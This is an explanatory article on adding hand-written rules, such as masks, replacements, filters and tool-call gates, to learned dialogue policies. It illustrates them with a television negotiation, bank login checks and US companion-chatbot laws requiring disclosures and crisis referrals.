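# Overriding a learned dialogue policy with hand-written rules

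## What a dialogue policy decides and where a rule can change it

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language, spoken or typed. A task-oriented system does this to get something done, such as finding a restaurant, resetting a password, issuing a refund or negotiating a price. At each step in the conversation, a component called the dialogue policy chooses the system's next action, which may be a question, an answer, an offer or a database search.

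Many dialogue systems now learn their policies from recorded conversations or by trial and error. A learned policy will sometimes choose an action that its operator would never permit, such as reading out account details to a customer who has not logged in. The operator can keep the policy and add a hand-written rule for such cases. An override is any change the rule makes to what the policy would otherwise have done. Overrides are easiest to build when the policy outputs its choice in an explicit, readable form, called an intermediate action, before the system writes a reply or runs an operation. Examples include `propose(price=150)` and a call to a booking tool.

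### How a system takes a turn

The classic design comes from spoken systems in call centres. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) describes it as a loop. A parser converts the user's utterance into a dialogue act, a label for what the utterance does, often with arguments that carry the details. The system then updates its dialogue state, the record of what the two sides have said, learned and done. The policy uses that state to choose the system's own act, and a generator turns the act into words. In symbols, aₜ = π(sₜ), where π is the policy, sₜ is the state at turn t and aₜ is the chosen action.

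In *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019) give the example of a user who has asked for a restaurant and now wants Italian food near the museum. The parser outputs `inform(food=Italian, near=museum)`, and the system adds the cuisine and place to the state, which already includes the request for a restaurant. The policy responds with an `inform` act whose arguments are the name Roma, the type, the food and the location, and the generator turns this into a sentence recommending Roma.

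Speech recognition errors make the state uncertain. Young and colleagues put word error rates at 15 to 30 per cent in places such as cars and public spaces, so the systems they review keep a probability for each of many possible states and choose an action using all of these probabilities. The POMDP in their title, a partially observable Markov decision process, is the mathematical model for making decisions under this kind of uncertainty. A rule that depends on the state must also account for the uncertainty, since "the user wants Italian food" may be only the most likely of several interpretations.

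An action can be a tool call as well as an utterance. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes how a language model uses software in five steps. The application sends the model a request and a list of available tools. The model returns a tool call, such as `get_weather` with Paris as the location. The application runs the code, sends the result back, and receives either a final reply or further calls. The tool call is therefore an intermediate action, and the application has its name and arguments before running any code.

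### Where the policy comes from

A hand-written policy is usually a flow chart, with nodes for states and actions and arcs for the user's possible inputs. The developer can see from the chart what the system will do in any foreseen case. Unforeseen cases cause trouble, and Young and colleagues call such systems expensive to build and often fragile in operation. In *Hybrid Code Networks*, Williams, Asadi and Zweig (2017) measured this fragility on a Microsoft customer-support system whose rules were written by support professionals. They labelled the correct system action at each turn of real dialogues. The rules got every action right in 64.9 per cent of the test dialogues about forgotten passwords and 42.1 per cent of those about blocked accounts, even though the labellers had broken ties in the rules' favour.

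Supervised learning replaces the flow chart with a neural network that imitates example dialogues. The developer collects dialogues that contain good system actions, and training adjusts the network until it assigns those actions a high probability in the situations where they occurred. In the support test, after about 30 training dialogues, a network of this kind ran longer before its first wrong action than the hand-written rules did. However, a policy trained this way is limited by the quality of its examples, and its only training objective is to match them.

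Reinforcement learning supplies the goal. The system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever raised it. Williams and colleagues trained a name-dialling system in this way against a simulated caller. Success earned 1 and failure 0, with a discount of 0.95 per turn to favour short calls, so a success in T system turns returned G = 0.95^(T−1): about 0.81 after five turns and 0.63 after ten. After each dialogue the training program changed the network's weights w by

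w ← w + α (Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ; w)) (G − b)

where hₜ is the dialogue so far, α sets the step size and b is an estimate of the current policy's average return. A dialogue that beats the average makes every action taken in it more likely, and a poor one makes them less likely. The formula contains nothing except the reward. If a forbidden shortcut ends in success, training reinforces the shortcut.

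Developers of language-model systems use the same two methods. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) describes a model trained on old logs to decide what to ask a user and when to stop. Reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score for question quality from 0.13 to 0.41, and its score for stopping at the right moment from 0.16 to 0.93. Supervised training taught the model when to stop but made its questions worse.

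An end-to-end model does without the separate steps. In its purest form one network reads the text of the conversation and writes the text of the reply, and nothing in between is legible to a developer. This saves a great deal of work, because nobody has to design a state or label training data for each component, and errors no longer pile up from one component to the next. The price is control. Williams and colleagues point out that such models lack a general way to add constraints, and their example is a bank that must have a customer logged in before it retrieves account information. (They call their own network end-to-end as well, but it chooses from a fixed list of action templates, so it does leave a readable decision.)

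Agents built on large language models fall between the two designs because their tool calls have names and arguments, but their replies are free text with no underlying dialogue act. Conventional business software enforces operating rules in code, through authorization checks and validation conditions. In an agent, as *AgenTest* (2026) describes, part of that logic is written as sentences in a prompt, which the model interprets as it runs.

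### A television sale in dialogue acts

A short negotiation shows which parts of an utterance an intermediate action keeps and which it drops. For *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) paid pairs of people to bargain over goods advertised on Craigslist, a classified-ads site. One pair bargained over a ten-year-old television listed at $275, and the buyer had a private target of $192.

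| What the speaker wrote, in substance | Dialogue act |
|---|---|
| The buyer says hello and asks whether the television is still for sale | `greet` |
| The seller says hello and confirms that it is | `greet` |
| The buyer asks about its condition and mentions a recent repair | `inquire` |
| The seller praises the condition and the new lamp, and reports no scratches | `inform` |
| The buyer finds 275 a little high for a 10-year-old set and suggests 150 | `propose(150)` |
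| The seller finds 150 too low and asks 245, with free delivery if the buyer lives nearby | `counter(245)` |
| The buyer offers 225, delivery included | `counter(225)` |
| The seller agrees | `agree` |
| The buyer thanks the seller | `agree` |
| The seller enters a formal offer of $225 | `offer(225)` |
| The buyer accepts it | `accept` |

The buyer's opening bid contains three numbers, 275, 10 and 150, and the dialogue act records only the 150, which is the offer. The act can also omit terms of an offer, as `counter(245)` omits the free delivery that the seller included in the price. He et al. intended this, so their generator uses the full conversation as well as the act to choose words.

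Two people wrote these lines, so the acts describe finished sentences. When a system plays the seller, its policy first outputs an act for each seller turn, such as `counter(245)`, and the wording follows.

### Five places where a rule can act

Suppose a learned policy takes the seller's place, and the owner of the television will not accept less than $230. A rule enforcing that minimum can act at five points in the turn.

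- A mask removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. After the buyer's `counter(225)`, the rule strikes `agree` from the options, and the policy has to pick something else.
- A replacement changes the chosen action or its arguments. The policy picks `counter(228)`, and the rule raises it to `counter(230)`.
- A filter rejects candidate replies whose labels or content break a rule. The generator offers several wordings of `counter(230)`, and the rule discards one that mentions a price of $220.
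- A recommendation suggests an action that the policy may ignore. A line in the model's prompt advises it to hold at $230, and the model may still settle for $225.
- A gate stands between an agent and its tools and refuses a call that breaks a rule. The agent calls the tool that enters formal offers, with 225 as the argument, and gets back an error message.

Several of these exist as product features. OpenAI lets a developer restrict a model to a subset of its tools for one request, which amounts to a mask, or force it to call a specific function. A gate fits after the application receives a tool call and before it runs the code. *PolicyGuard* (2026) places its check there. It intercepts every call that would change data and returns blocked calls to the agent with advice on how to fix them. The check is a language model, so it resembles a hand-written gate only in its position.

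Names vary widely. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to couple language models with rules, uses "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose" for an arrangement that includes the gate, and lists guardrail, action gating and policy enforcement point as other names for the arrangement. In its "Rules Steer the Model" pattern, the rules choose every step of the conversation and the model only phrases the questions. This goes beyond an override, because no learned policy remains to correct.

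Where a rule acts determines what it can prevent. In the television sale, the seller agreed to $225 in words two turns before entering the formal offer. A gate on the offer tool would have stopped the entry but left the buyer with a broken promise. A mask on `agree` would have prevented the promise itself. Handschuh and colleagues also note that a model may waste turns on proposals that the rules then reject.

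Recommendations differ from the other four because the policy can ignore them. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that a prompt can make a model more likely to follow a workflow but cannot guarantee it, and that past some point each added rule competes with the others for the model's attention. The survey *A Desideratum for Conversational Agents* (2025) cites a benchmark in which models often departed from an explicit flow in their instructions when conversations differed from the expected kind.

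### Why a readable decision matters

When the action is `counter(price=225)`, one line of code can enforce the owner's limit by comparing the price with 230. The comparison gives the same answer every time, and a developer can test it without running a conversation. Enforcing the same limit on free text requires determining whether a sentence makes an offer, which number is the offer, and whether "meet me in the middle" names a price. This usually takes another model, which makes its own errors.

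Those errors can outweigh the benefit of the rules. Handschuh and colleagues ran a telephone-triage protocol on 14 simulated callers, first with a language model handling the whole call, and separately with rules choosing each step while a second model judged whether the caller's free-text answer had settled the question. The model alone was right in 274 of 280 runs, and the version with rules in only 243. All the errors in the version with rules had a single cause, a fault in the judge. After one correction to the judge, that version was right in 278 of 280 runs, and in 199 of 200 with new callers, about the same as the model alone. The fault was easy to locate because the system had recorded each verdict with its reason, but the rules had been acting on wrong verdicts until someone checked.

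With readable actions, a rule that depends on what the user said can still go wrong if the parser misreads the user. The system has an exact record of its own `counter(230)` because its policy produced that action, but it gets the buyer's `propose(150)` only from the parser.

A rule also cannot test what the action leaves out. A limit on the price argument would pass `counter(245)` whether or not the reply also offered free delivery. The same gap appears on a larger scale in *τ²-bench*, a widely used test for customer-service agents, which gives each agent a written policy, tools that read data and tools that change it (*PolicyGuide*, 2026). *LEANGUARD* (2026) translates the policies for the benchmark's retail, airline and telecom domains into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, producing 45 rules over 43 tools. The translation covers only the part of each policy that a check on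 tool calls can enforce. Two of the rules are also stricter than the policy they translate, so they may block calls that the policy allows. That would be a wrongful override, in which a rule changes or blocks an action that was right.

Anyone who adds rules to a learned policy therefore has to know what the rules are for. For some tasks, there are few rules worth writing. Williams and colleagues gave their support system no mask because any question could sensibly follow any other. When a rule is worth having, the designer has to choose which of the five places to apply it in and define actions that contain the details it needs to test. Counting blocked violations is not enough to show whether the rule helps. In the *PolicyGuard* experiments, 24 of the 50 airline tasks required the agent to refuse and 26 required it to act, so a gate that blocked every change could do well on the refusals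 but would fail every task that required action.

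## What overrides are used for

Operators may add rules to a learned policy to make the system check something before it acts, deliver a notice, bargain in a certain way, or stop repeating a known mistake. They may also use rules to compensate for limited training data, apply a new company policy immediately, or handle an emergency. If occasional failures are tolerable, more training or an instruction in the prompt may have the same effect. If no failure is acceptable, the rule should be written in code, and the code needs reliable access to the facts it checks.

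### Preconditions

A precondition is a fact that must be true before the system may take an action. A bank's rule might forbid any action that reads out account data until the customer has logged in. The rule should get the login status from the bank's authentication service, because anyone can type "I've already logged in" and a language model may accept it. When the status is missing, the rule should treat the customer as logged out. A customer who had already logged in then has to do so again, but the opposite default would give strangers access to accounts.

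The usual alternative to an override is to adjust the reward so that the policy learns to respect a precondition. Williams (2008), in *Integrating expert knowledge into POMDP optimization for spoken dialog systems*, argued against this because businesses need to know that a system will never print a ticket before asking for the origin city, and a reward expresses "merely preferences". In his system, a hand-written controller listed the permitted actions at each turn, and the learned policy chose among them.

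The rewards in his own system, a voice dialer at AT&T, make it possible to test the argument. Each system action costs 1 point, a correct transfer earns 20 and a wrong one loses 20. The business rule is that the dialer must ask the caller to confirm the name before it transfers the call. Suppose that the dialer has the right name with probability p and always understands the caller's yes or no. Suppose also that after a no it asks for the name again, confirms it and transfers correctly, which is worth 20 − 3 = 17 points. Transferring at once then scores better than confirming first whenever

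(1 − p)(L + 18) < 1

where L is the loss for a wrong transfer. With L = 20, the best policy skips confirmation once p exceeds about 97.4 per cent. Raising L to 1,000 moves the threshold to about 99.9 per cent. A heavier penalty for bad outcomes makes violations rarer, but some value of p always remains at which breaking the rule pays.

A designer could penalise every transfer that lacks a confirmation. The dialer can always confirm first, and loses only 1 point by doing so. Any penalty above 1 point therefore makes breaking the rule worse than following it, so the optimal policy never breaks it. Williams's argument is therefore too strong as a claim about perfect optimisation.

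The claim holds up better for the policies that training produces in practice. In Williams's early experiments, many combinations of state and action had few samples, which distorted the estimates and led to what he calls spurious policies. A penalty in the reward also works only during training, so it cannot stop a bad choice in an unfamiliar situation once the system is in use. Williams did not count the transfers that his unrestricted policy made without confirmation, so it is unknown how often this would have happened in the dialer.

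He also objected that extra rewards complicate the design of the state. This objection is weaker, because his own rule needs a record of whether the system has asked for confirmation. The rule also guarantees only what the system does. It can ensure that the system asks for the origin city, but it can't prevent the speech recogniser from mistaking "Boston" for "Austin".

A prompt cannot guarantee that the rule is followed either. *LLM-as-Code* attributes this to the way a language model samples each decision from a probability distribution, so that a small chance of error at each step accumulates over a long task. If a model follows an instruction on 99 per cent of turns, and the turns are independent, it will get through 20 turns without a breach about 82 per cent of the time. A stronger model improves that figure but still cannot guarantee compliance. In the paper's experiment, a code-driven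 agent completed 86.8 per cent of a set of computer tasks, against 72.1 per cent for the same model on a public leaderboard, but these figures count finished tasks rather than broken rules.

### Obligations

Some overrides ensure that the system meets an obligation, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine or reading out the terms of a loan. The rule either inserts the notice itself or blocks every other action until the user has received it.

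A rule that enforces a required disclosure needs a record of what reached the user and when. The policy's choice of `inform(terms)` is weak evidence that the user received the terms, because the generator may shorten them and a caller may hang up halfway through. New York requires AI companions to notify users that they are not communicating with a human. According to Counsel Stack's *Notifications* (2026), this notice is required at the beginning of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. A rule that follows this schedule needs a clock and a record that lasts from one session to the next. If the record is lost, the system can repeat the notice.

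The wording and schedule of the notice are known in advance, so the application can display it without involving the policy. Training or prompting could make the notice more frequent, but there is little for a model to learn.

### Strategy and values

Other rules govern how the system pursues its goal. In the television sale, the owner might want the seller to lower the price by no more than $15 in one turn and never go below $230. To apply these limits, the system needs the seller's last offer, and also the buyer's bids if concessions depend on them. If the parser mistook the 10 in "10-year-old set" for a bid, the seller would respond to an offer the buyer hadn't made.

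Rules about values, such as honesty, can only work if the policy's action specifies more than a price. An owner may forbid the seller to invent a rival buyer, but if the policy outputs only `inform`, that act covers both an invented buyer and a comment about the lamp for sale, so a rule can't block one without blocking the other.

Much of strategy is preference. An owner would rather get $245 than $240, but might take $240 for a quick sale. A reward based on the sale price, with a penalty for failed negotiations, can express that trade-off and adapt to different buyers, which a fixed $15 step cannot. Advice in a prompt may also be enough. The $230 minimum is a constraint, and it is better to keep it in code even when training shapes how the agent negotiates above it.

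### Faults, thin data and changes of policy

Some rules do the work of training that has not happened yet.

A travel system may keep asking for a date that the user has already given. A rule can prevent this by removing `request(date)` whenever the dialogue state contains a date. If the parser missed the date, the rule doesn't apply and the problem remains. If the parser recorded the wrong date, the rule blocks the question that would have exposed the error, which is a wrongful override. It is safer to apply the rule only to dates that the user has confirmed. Williams similarly allowed his dialer to ask for the name again after recognising one. Retraining on corrected conversations is the lasting fix. Until then, a prompt instruction may be enough, since a repeated question is usually annoying rather than dangerous.

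When a new system has seen few conversations, the developer can use rules to limit it to actions that make sense at each stage. On the first turn, for example, Williams's dialer could only ask whom the caller wanted. Without such rules, the policy uses its few examples to learn things the developer already knew. In Williams's simulations, the restricted policy needed far fewer training dialogues to reach about the same success rate as the unrestricted one. The unrestricted policy eventually caught up, so the benefit fades as data accumulates, but any mistake in the restrictions remains. The rule must also identify the stage correctly, or it will offer the wrong set of actions. The direct alternative is to collect more data. Changing the reward or adding a prompt can help, but neither adds examples of how real users behave.

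Overrides can apply a change of company policy before new training data is available. If a shop shortens its returns period from 60 days to 30, a model trained on old conversations will still generate replies that give the period as 60. A check on the refund tool can apply the new limit immediately if it has the purchase date and the date the new terms take effect, since earlier customers may keep the old terms. If either date is missing, the case should go to a member of staff. Changing the reward has no effect until the next training run. The developer can edit the prompt within the hour, and should do so because the model's replies may otherwise offer a refund that the tool then rejects.

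### Emergencies

When a user mentions suicide, an emergency rule interrupts the dialogue and refers the user to a crisis service. The rule is hard to trigger correctly because it depends on what the user means, and a message might be a song lyric, a question about a friend or a veiled statement of intent. A keyword list will flag a history question about suicide and miss "I won't be around by Friday". A learned detector can use the context, but it also makes errors. Code can guarantee the referral only once the emergency has been detected. If the detector misses it, the learned policy has to respond alone, so the policy still needs training and prompts for handling distress.

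A California bill, AB 1988, describes one such rule in detail. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), the trigger is a statement that, judged by context and not keywords alone, reasonably indicates an intent to harm oneself or others. The first such statement brings a warning and contact details for the American 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. A second within 72 hours stops the conversation until a human moderator has reviewed it. An April 2026 amendment replaced the original bill's 20-minute pause with this review. The bill passed the Assembly, but its author cancelled a final Senate committee hearing in June, and it had not become law when GovBuddy last checked in July.

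The two stages reflect the different consequences of a false alarm. An unnecessary referral takes a few seconds to read, but an unnecessary suspension cuts off a conversation, perhaps one a user was relying on, until someone is free to look at it.

### Messages required by law

Part of this is now a legal duty for some systems. California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Mondaq, *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect*, 2026). It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service, so neither the bank nor the television seller would be covered.

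The enacted text, in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires three kinds of message:

- If a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human, the operator must give clear notice that it is artificial.
- If a user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, the operator must refer the user to a crisis service. An operator with no protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content may not let the chatbot engage with users at all.
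- If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is interacting with AI and, at least every three hours, remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

The law specifies when operators must issue a referral but lets them choose the detector and the wording. From 1 July 2027, operators must report how many referrals they issued in the previous year, so a rule that issues a referral must also log it. A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

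New York's law has been in force since 5 November 2025, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. It also requires the operator to detect suicidal expressions and refer the user to a crisis service. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that the law does not define an "expression" of self-harm or specify what makes a protocol reasonable beyond the referral. The developer therefore has to decide what triggers the referral with little guidance from the statute.

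These duties changed again on 10 September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, which keeps SB 243's suicide protocol but replaces its provisions for known minors. The new text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires a documented crisis protocol for chatbots that admit children. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that would risk serious harm to the child, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis helpline. An operator that does not determine users' ages must apply the law's main protections for children to everyone.

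The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new requirements start on 1 July, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Since the act also deletes the old three-hour reminder requirement, California appears to have no such requirement for the first half of 2027. A developer who hard-coded the 2025 rule will have to revise it, and a chatbot that also serves New York will still need that state's three-hour notice.

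AB 1609, which the governor signed on 28 September 2026, covers customer-service chatbots at businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), a business may not present its chatbot as human. When a customer asks for a person, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect one within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. The override is a transfer rule, which has to recognise ordinary spoken or typed requests as well as menu choices.

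Other states have followed. Oregon and Washington passed companion-chatbot laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), Oregon's law requires chatbots to interrupt conversations to refer users in crisis for help. Tennessee forbids AI systems to present themselves as licensed mental health professionals. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with companion-chatbot laws by mid-2026 but lists eleven.

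### A form for writing a rule

Before coding a rule, its author should write down its trigger, the evidence it needs, the action it takes, its priority over other rules, the fallback when evidence is missing, its owner and its review date. The table gives these details for the bank's login rule and for a rule about suicide in a Californian companion chatbot that allows child users.

| Entry | Login before account data | Suicide or self-harm |
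|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The policy chooses an action that reads or changes account data | The detector labels a user's message as expressing suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm |
| Evidence needed | Login status and customer number for this session, from the authentication service | The message, the preceding turns, the detector's label and score, and the user's age group |
| Action | Block the action and substitute `request(login)` | Interrupt the current action, send the approved message with 988 contact details, and log the referral; for a child in imminent danger, notify a linked parent where safe or connect the child to a helpline |
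| Priority | Above rules on strategy and repair, below emergencies | Above all other rules |
| Fallback | If the service does not answer, treat the customer as logged out and offer a human agent | If the detector fails, keep crisis contacts on screen and alert staff; if the age is unknown, apply the protections for children |
| Owner | Head of account security | Clinical safety lead |
| Review date | Every six months, and whenever a new tool can reach account data | 1 January and 1 July 2027, when California's duties change |

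When evidence is missing, the bank's system does not act, but the companion chatbot shows the crisis contacts, because withholding them by mistake is more dangerous than showing them by mistake.

Priority matters when two rules apply to the same message. For example, a logged-out customer might ask for a balance and mention suicide in one sentence. With only the login rule, the system would request a password. If the bank also had an emergency rule, the system would follow the priorities in the table and send the crisis referral first. The customer would still have to log in to get account data, because priority decides which reply the customer gets and does not cancel the other check.

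The owner needs the authority to change the rule and enough knowledge to judge whether a blocked action was right. If the rule was written to repair a fault in the policy or to cover situations with little training data, the review date is also the time to check whether the policy still needs the rule.

### What builders can write today

Commercial and open-source tools already let developers write many of these rules, though some tools leave little for a rule to override. Rasa, which makes software for building assistants, has developers write flows that set out the steps of a task. Rasa's *Business Logic* describes how a language model turns each user message into structured commands. According to Rasa's *Command Generator*, the model's prompt contains the conversation so far, the active flow, the piece of information the system is asking for and other flows that may be relevant. One message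 can both answer a question and request a new flow.

Rasa's *Dialogue Understanding* says that the model can suggest the next steps but cannot execute them. The flow is therefore a hand-written policy, and the model works more like a parser. A login check can be an ordinary step in the flow instead of an override. The model can still misunderstand the user and issue the wrong command, in which case the assistant may run the wrong flow exactly as written.

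Rasa also supplies ready-made flows for common detours, such as a user who cancels halfway through a task or goes back to clarify an earlier answer. These cover some of the repairs a developer would otherwise write by hand. Older tutorials may use the single-step or multi-step command generators, which Rasa's *LLM Command Generators* marks as deprecated and due for removal in Rasa 4.0.

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for controlling language-model applications, also uses flows, which can tie an event to a response. In an example from NVIDIA's *LLM Flows*, the flow waits for the user to say something and then has the bot say something like "How are you". When the user types "hi", the bot answers "Hi there, how are you today?" The developer decides when the bot responds and roughly what it says, and the language model chooses the words. This works well for a greeting or a request to log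 in, but the developer should send fixed text for a loan disclosure or an approved crisis message, because a paraphrase could drop a term of the loan or the number to call.

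## Defining actions that people and rules can read

How a developer defines a system's actions determines which rules people can write for it later. Actions with little detail are easy to label and learn, but much of what each reply says then appears only in its wording, which simple code cannot check. Each added detail lets rules check more, but someone has to define it, label it in the training data and make the parser recognise it.

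Suppose the seller of the television says, "I can do $245 and deliver it for free." Five common kinds of action would record that line as follows.

| Kind of action | Record of the line | What a rule can test | What stays in the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse dialogue act | `counter(245)` | The type of move and the price | Free delivery |
| Action template | `template_12(245)`, where template 12 is "I can do [price] and deliver it for free" | The template's number and the price | Nothing, if someone has noted which templates promise delivery |
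| General conversational act | On-topic statement | Whether the system changes the subject or asks a question | The price and the delivery |
| Canonical sentence | `seller offer lower price with free delivery` | Whether the sentence is on a list | The amount |
| Tool call | None until the seller enters `offer(245)` | The tool and its arguments | Everything said before the call, and any terms the tool has no argument for |

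### Five kinds of action

A coarse dialogue act keeps the main move of an utterance and drops most of the rest. He et al. used fewer than ten intents, such as `inquire` and `counter`, and for Craigslist sales the only argument was the price. The small set also helped training. They used reinforcement learning to train models to get the best price as buyer or seller. When the model chose words directly, three sentences made up 81.6 per cent of its utterances, and people rated its human-likeness 1.7 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for a model that chose acts.

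The price in these acts is approximate because the learned policy expresses it on a scale with only two decimal places. For a seller, 1 on this scale is the listing price and 0 is 70 per cent of it. On the $275 television, a step of 0.01 is about 83 cents. A price of $230 becomes 0.45, which converts back to $229.63, so a rule with a strict $230 minimum would reject it. The rule should test the dollar figure that the buyer will see.

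An action template is a sentence with gaps, such as "How about [price]?". In some systems, including Hybrid Code Networks, the policy chooses among templates. The developer can read every template in advance, but each combination of terms needs its own, so a seller with three delivery options and an optional cash discount needs six templates for one counteroffer.

He et al. use templates only in the generator, which finds a human-written sentence with the right intent and replaces its price. Delivery is not an argument of the action, so a promise of delivery in the original sentence stays in the template. If the policy chooses `counter(245)`, the generator can add an offer of free delivery that the policy didn't choose.

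*Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts* (Xu, Wu and Wu, 2018) defines seven acts for open-ended chat, where there is no price or booking to record. Six of them specify whether the speaker stays on the topic or changes it, and whether the speaker makes a statement, asks a question or gives an answer. The seventh covers greetings, thanks and requests. A rule could use these acts to stop a chatbot from changing the topic twice in a row.

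Even such broad acts are hard to label. Three annotators reached a kappa of 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on their labels was right on 70.1 per cent of test utterances, which is modest given that on-topic statements alone made up 55.8 per cent of the labelled data.

The acts made one side effect of training easy to count. When Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to encourage long and relevant conversations, the share of simulated dialogues with a change of topic rose from 65.4 to 94.4 per cent. In a separate test, the share of replies that judges found senseless, irrelevant or ungrammatical rose from 27.9 to 34.1 per cent. An operator who saw those figures could write a rule to limit changes of topic.

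Canonical sentences save the developer from inventing a list of acts. *Unsupervised Extraction of Dialogue Policies from Conversations* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2024) used a language model to write a short description of each turn in a set of transcripts, such as `bot ask for city`. A clustering program then grouped similar descriptions and labelled each group with its most common wording.

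The resulting labels are easy to read but can be wrong or oddly specific. One extracted policy for playing a song has the bot announce that a movie is playing. Another includes `user request to play song on kitchen speaker`, although the user in the sample conversation changes the request to the bedroom. Covering the bedroom requires a new sentence, whereas an act such as `play(speaker=kitchen)` would need only a different value.

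Sreedhar and colleagues checked the labels against 20 conversations they had annotated by hand. Their tuned model labelled 70 per cent of user turns and 87 per cent of bot turns correctly, while OpenAI's text-davinci-003 labelled 86 and 93 per cent correctly. They counted a label as correct if its similarity to the human label exceeded 0.8, so a label with one important word wrong might still pass. They advise having an expert inspect any extracted policy before use.

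Tool calls need no parser, because the agent outputs them in a fixed format. Baidya, Das and Gao (2025), in *The Behavior Gap*, needed a classifier to work out which tools human support staff had used, but they already had an exact record of the language-model agent's calls. Their support agent had four tools, for sharing a screen, looking up knowledge, looking up a customer, and escalating or transferring the case. A rule could require a customer lookup before any transfer. The human conversations in that dataset averaged 120 turns, however, and an agent can give bad advice or make a promise without calling any of the four tools. (Planned moves play a similar role in Cicero, a program for the board game Diplomacy.)

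A developer can include tool calls in the same set of actions as dialogue acts. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of function calling in conversation, treats a function call as one of five acts, alongside informing the user, seeking information, rejecting a request and "other", so it can check whether the agent should have called a tool at all. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the right kind of act 73.13 per cent of the time. Models' errors included calling a function instead of asking a question, and replying to the user instead of calling a function.

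### What a delivery argument costs

Suppose delivering the television costs its owner $20. An offer of $245 with free delivery leaves $225, which is below the $230 minimum. With the action `counter(price=245, delivery=free)`, a rule can subtract the $20 and raise the price to $250.

The developer first has to define the delivery argument. In the original dialogue, the seller offered free delivery only if the buyer lived nearby, so the values "free" and "not free" are not enough. Four values might be enough: `free`, `conditional`, `none` and `unstated`. Annotators also need to know whether an earlier promise still stands when a later offer does not mention delivery.

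Someone would also have to label the new argument in the 6,682 dialogues that He and colleagues collected. The dialogues average 9.2 turns, or about 61,000 turns in all, so one annotator working at ten seconds a turn would need about 170 hours. Using patterns in a parser would take less work, but they would have to recognise "drop it off" and "bring it over", and distinguish "I can deliver" from "I can't deliver" and "can you deliver?" The policy would also have to learn four versions of every counteroffer from the same dialogues.

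Buyers may ask for extras other than delivery. One buyer in the Craigslist data asked for a couple of movies with a DVD player, and no developer can foresee every such request. A simpler design adds a single yes-or-no argument, `extras`, for any offer that includes something besides the price. A rule can then hold those offers for the owner's approval, but it cannot calculate what the extras cost. For the television, it makes sense to use `extras` for everything except delivery, which needs its own argument so that the rule can subtract its cost.

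### How a rule-based parser reads the buyer

Because their acts were coarse, He and colleagues could write a simple three-step parser by hand to label the user's messages.

1. It finds prices and other entities. A number with a dollar sign is a price. Any other number counts as a price if the words on either side of it also appear next to prices in the training data and the number is at most 1.5 times the listing price, which is $412.50 for the television. The 10 in "10 year old TV" should fail this test, since "year" rarely follows a price.
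2. It looks for keyword patterns, such as "hello" for `greet`, "go lower" for `vague-price` or a question word at the start for `inquire`.
3. It checks an ordered list of rules and takes the first match. The first price in a conversation makes the act `propose`, and a new price later makes it `counter`. If no rule matches, the act is `unknown`.

Suppose the seller has asked for $245 and the buyer answers, "No problem, that works." The parser labels this acceptance as `disagree`. "That works" matches a pattern for `agree`, but "no" matches a pattern for `disagree`, and the `agree` rule applies only when the `disagree` rule does not.

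If an override lowers the price by $15 after each refusal, down to the $230 minimum, the seller's next action is `counter(230)`, and the owner loses $15 on a price the buyer had already accepted. The learned policy cannot correct the mistake, because in this design it receives the acts without the words. The log of acts also looks normal, with a refusal followed by a permitted concession. Someone has to compare the log with the transcript to find the error.

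If the buyer had written "I'll take it", no pattern would have matched, and the parser would have output `unknown`. That is safer, because a rule can respond to `unknown` by asking whether the buyer accepts. The developer can add an exception for "no problem", but "not bad, deal" will fail in the same way.

### Parsers built on language models

A current language model should have little trouble labelling "No problem, that works," but it is less accurate over a full set of acts. Baidya and colleagues gave GPT-4o a few examples and measured its F1, which combines how many of its labels were right with how many of the true labels it found. It scored 0.771 on ten task acts, such as `request` and `book`, and 0.745 on a more general set. The classifier in *CONFETTI* found at least one correct label 92.8 per cent of the time, but it had only five labels to choose from and could miss others that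 applied.

Acts can be much harder to label in unfamiliar kinds of conversation. *Understanding Clinical Cognitive Dialogues Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on clinical dialogues. Without examples or further training, the models labelled 23.4 to 42.0 per cent of acts correctly, and the best tuned model reached 48.0 per cent. That model's macro-F1, which gives rare acts the same weight as common ones, was only 0.172. Poor results on rare acts matter because rules often concern rare events, such as a complaint or a request to cancel.

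He and colleagues give no accuracy figure for their parser, so we can't tell from these results how much a language model would improve on it. In *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?*, Kwon, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found that Flan-T5, a small model they had trained for each task, beat GPT-4 on most of their tests of labelling negotiation dialogues, so the largest model is not always the best choice. The models labelled strategies less accurately than dialogue acts, so a rule about bargaining tactics would be triggered less reliably than one about offers.

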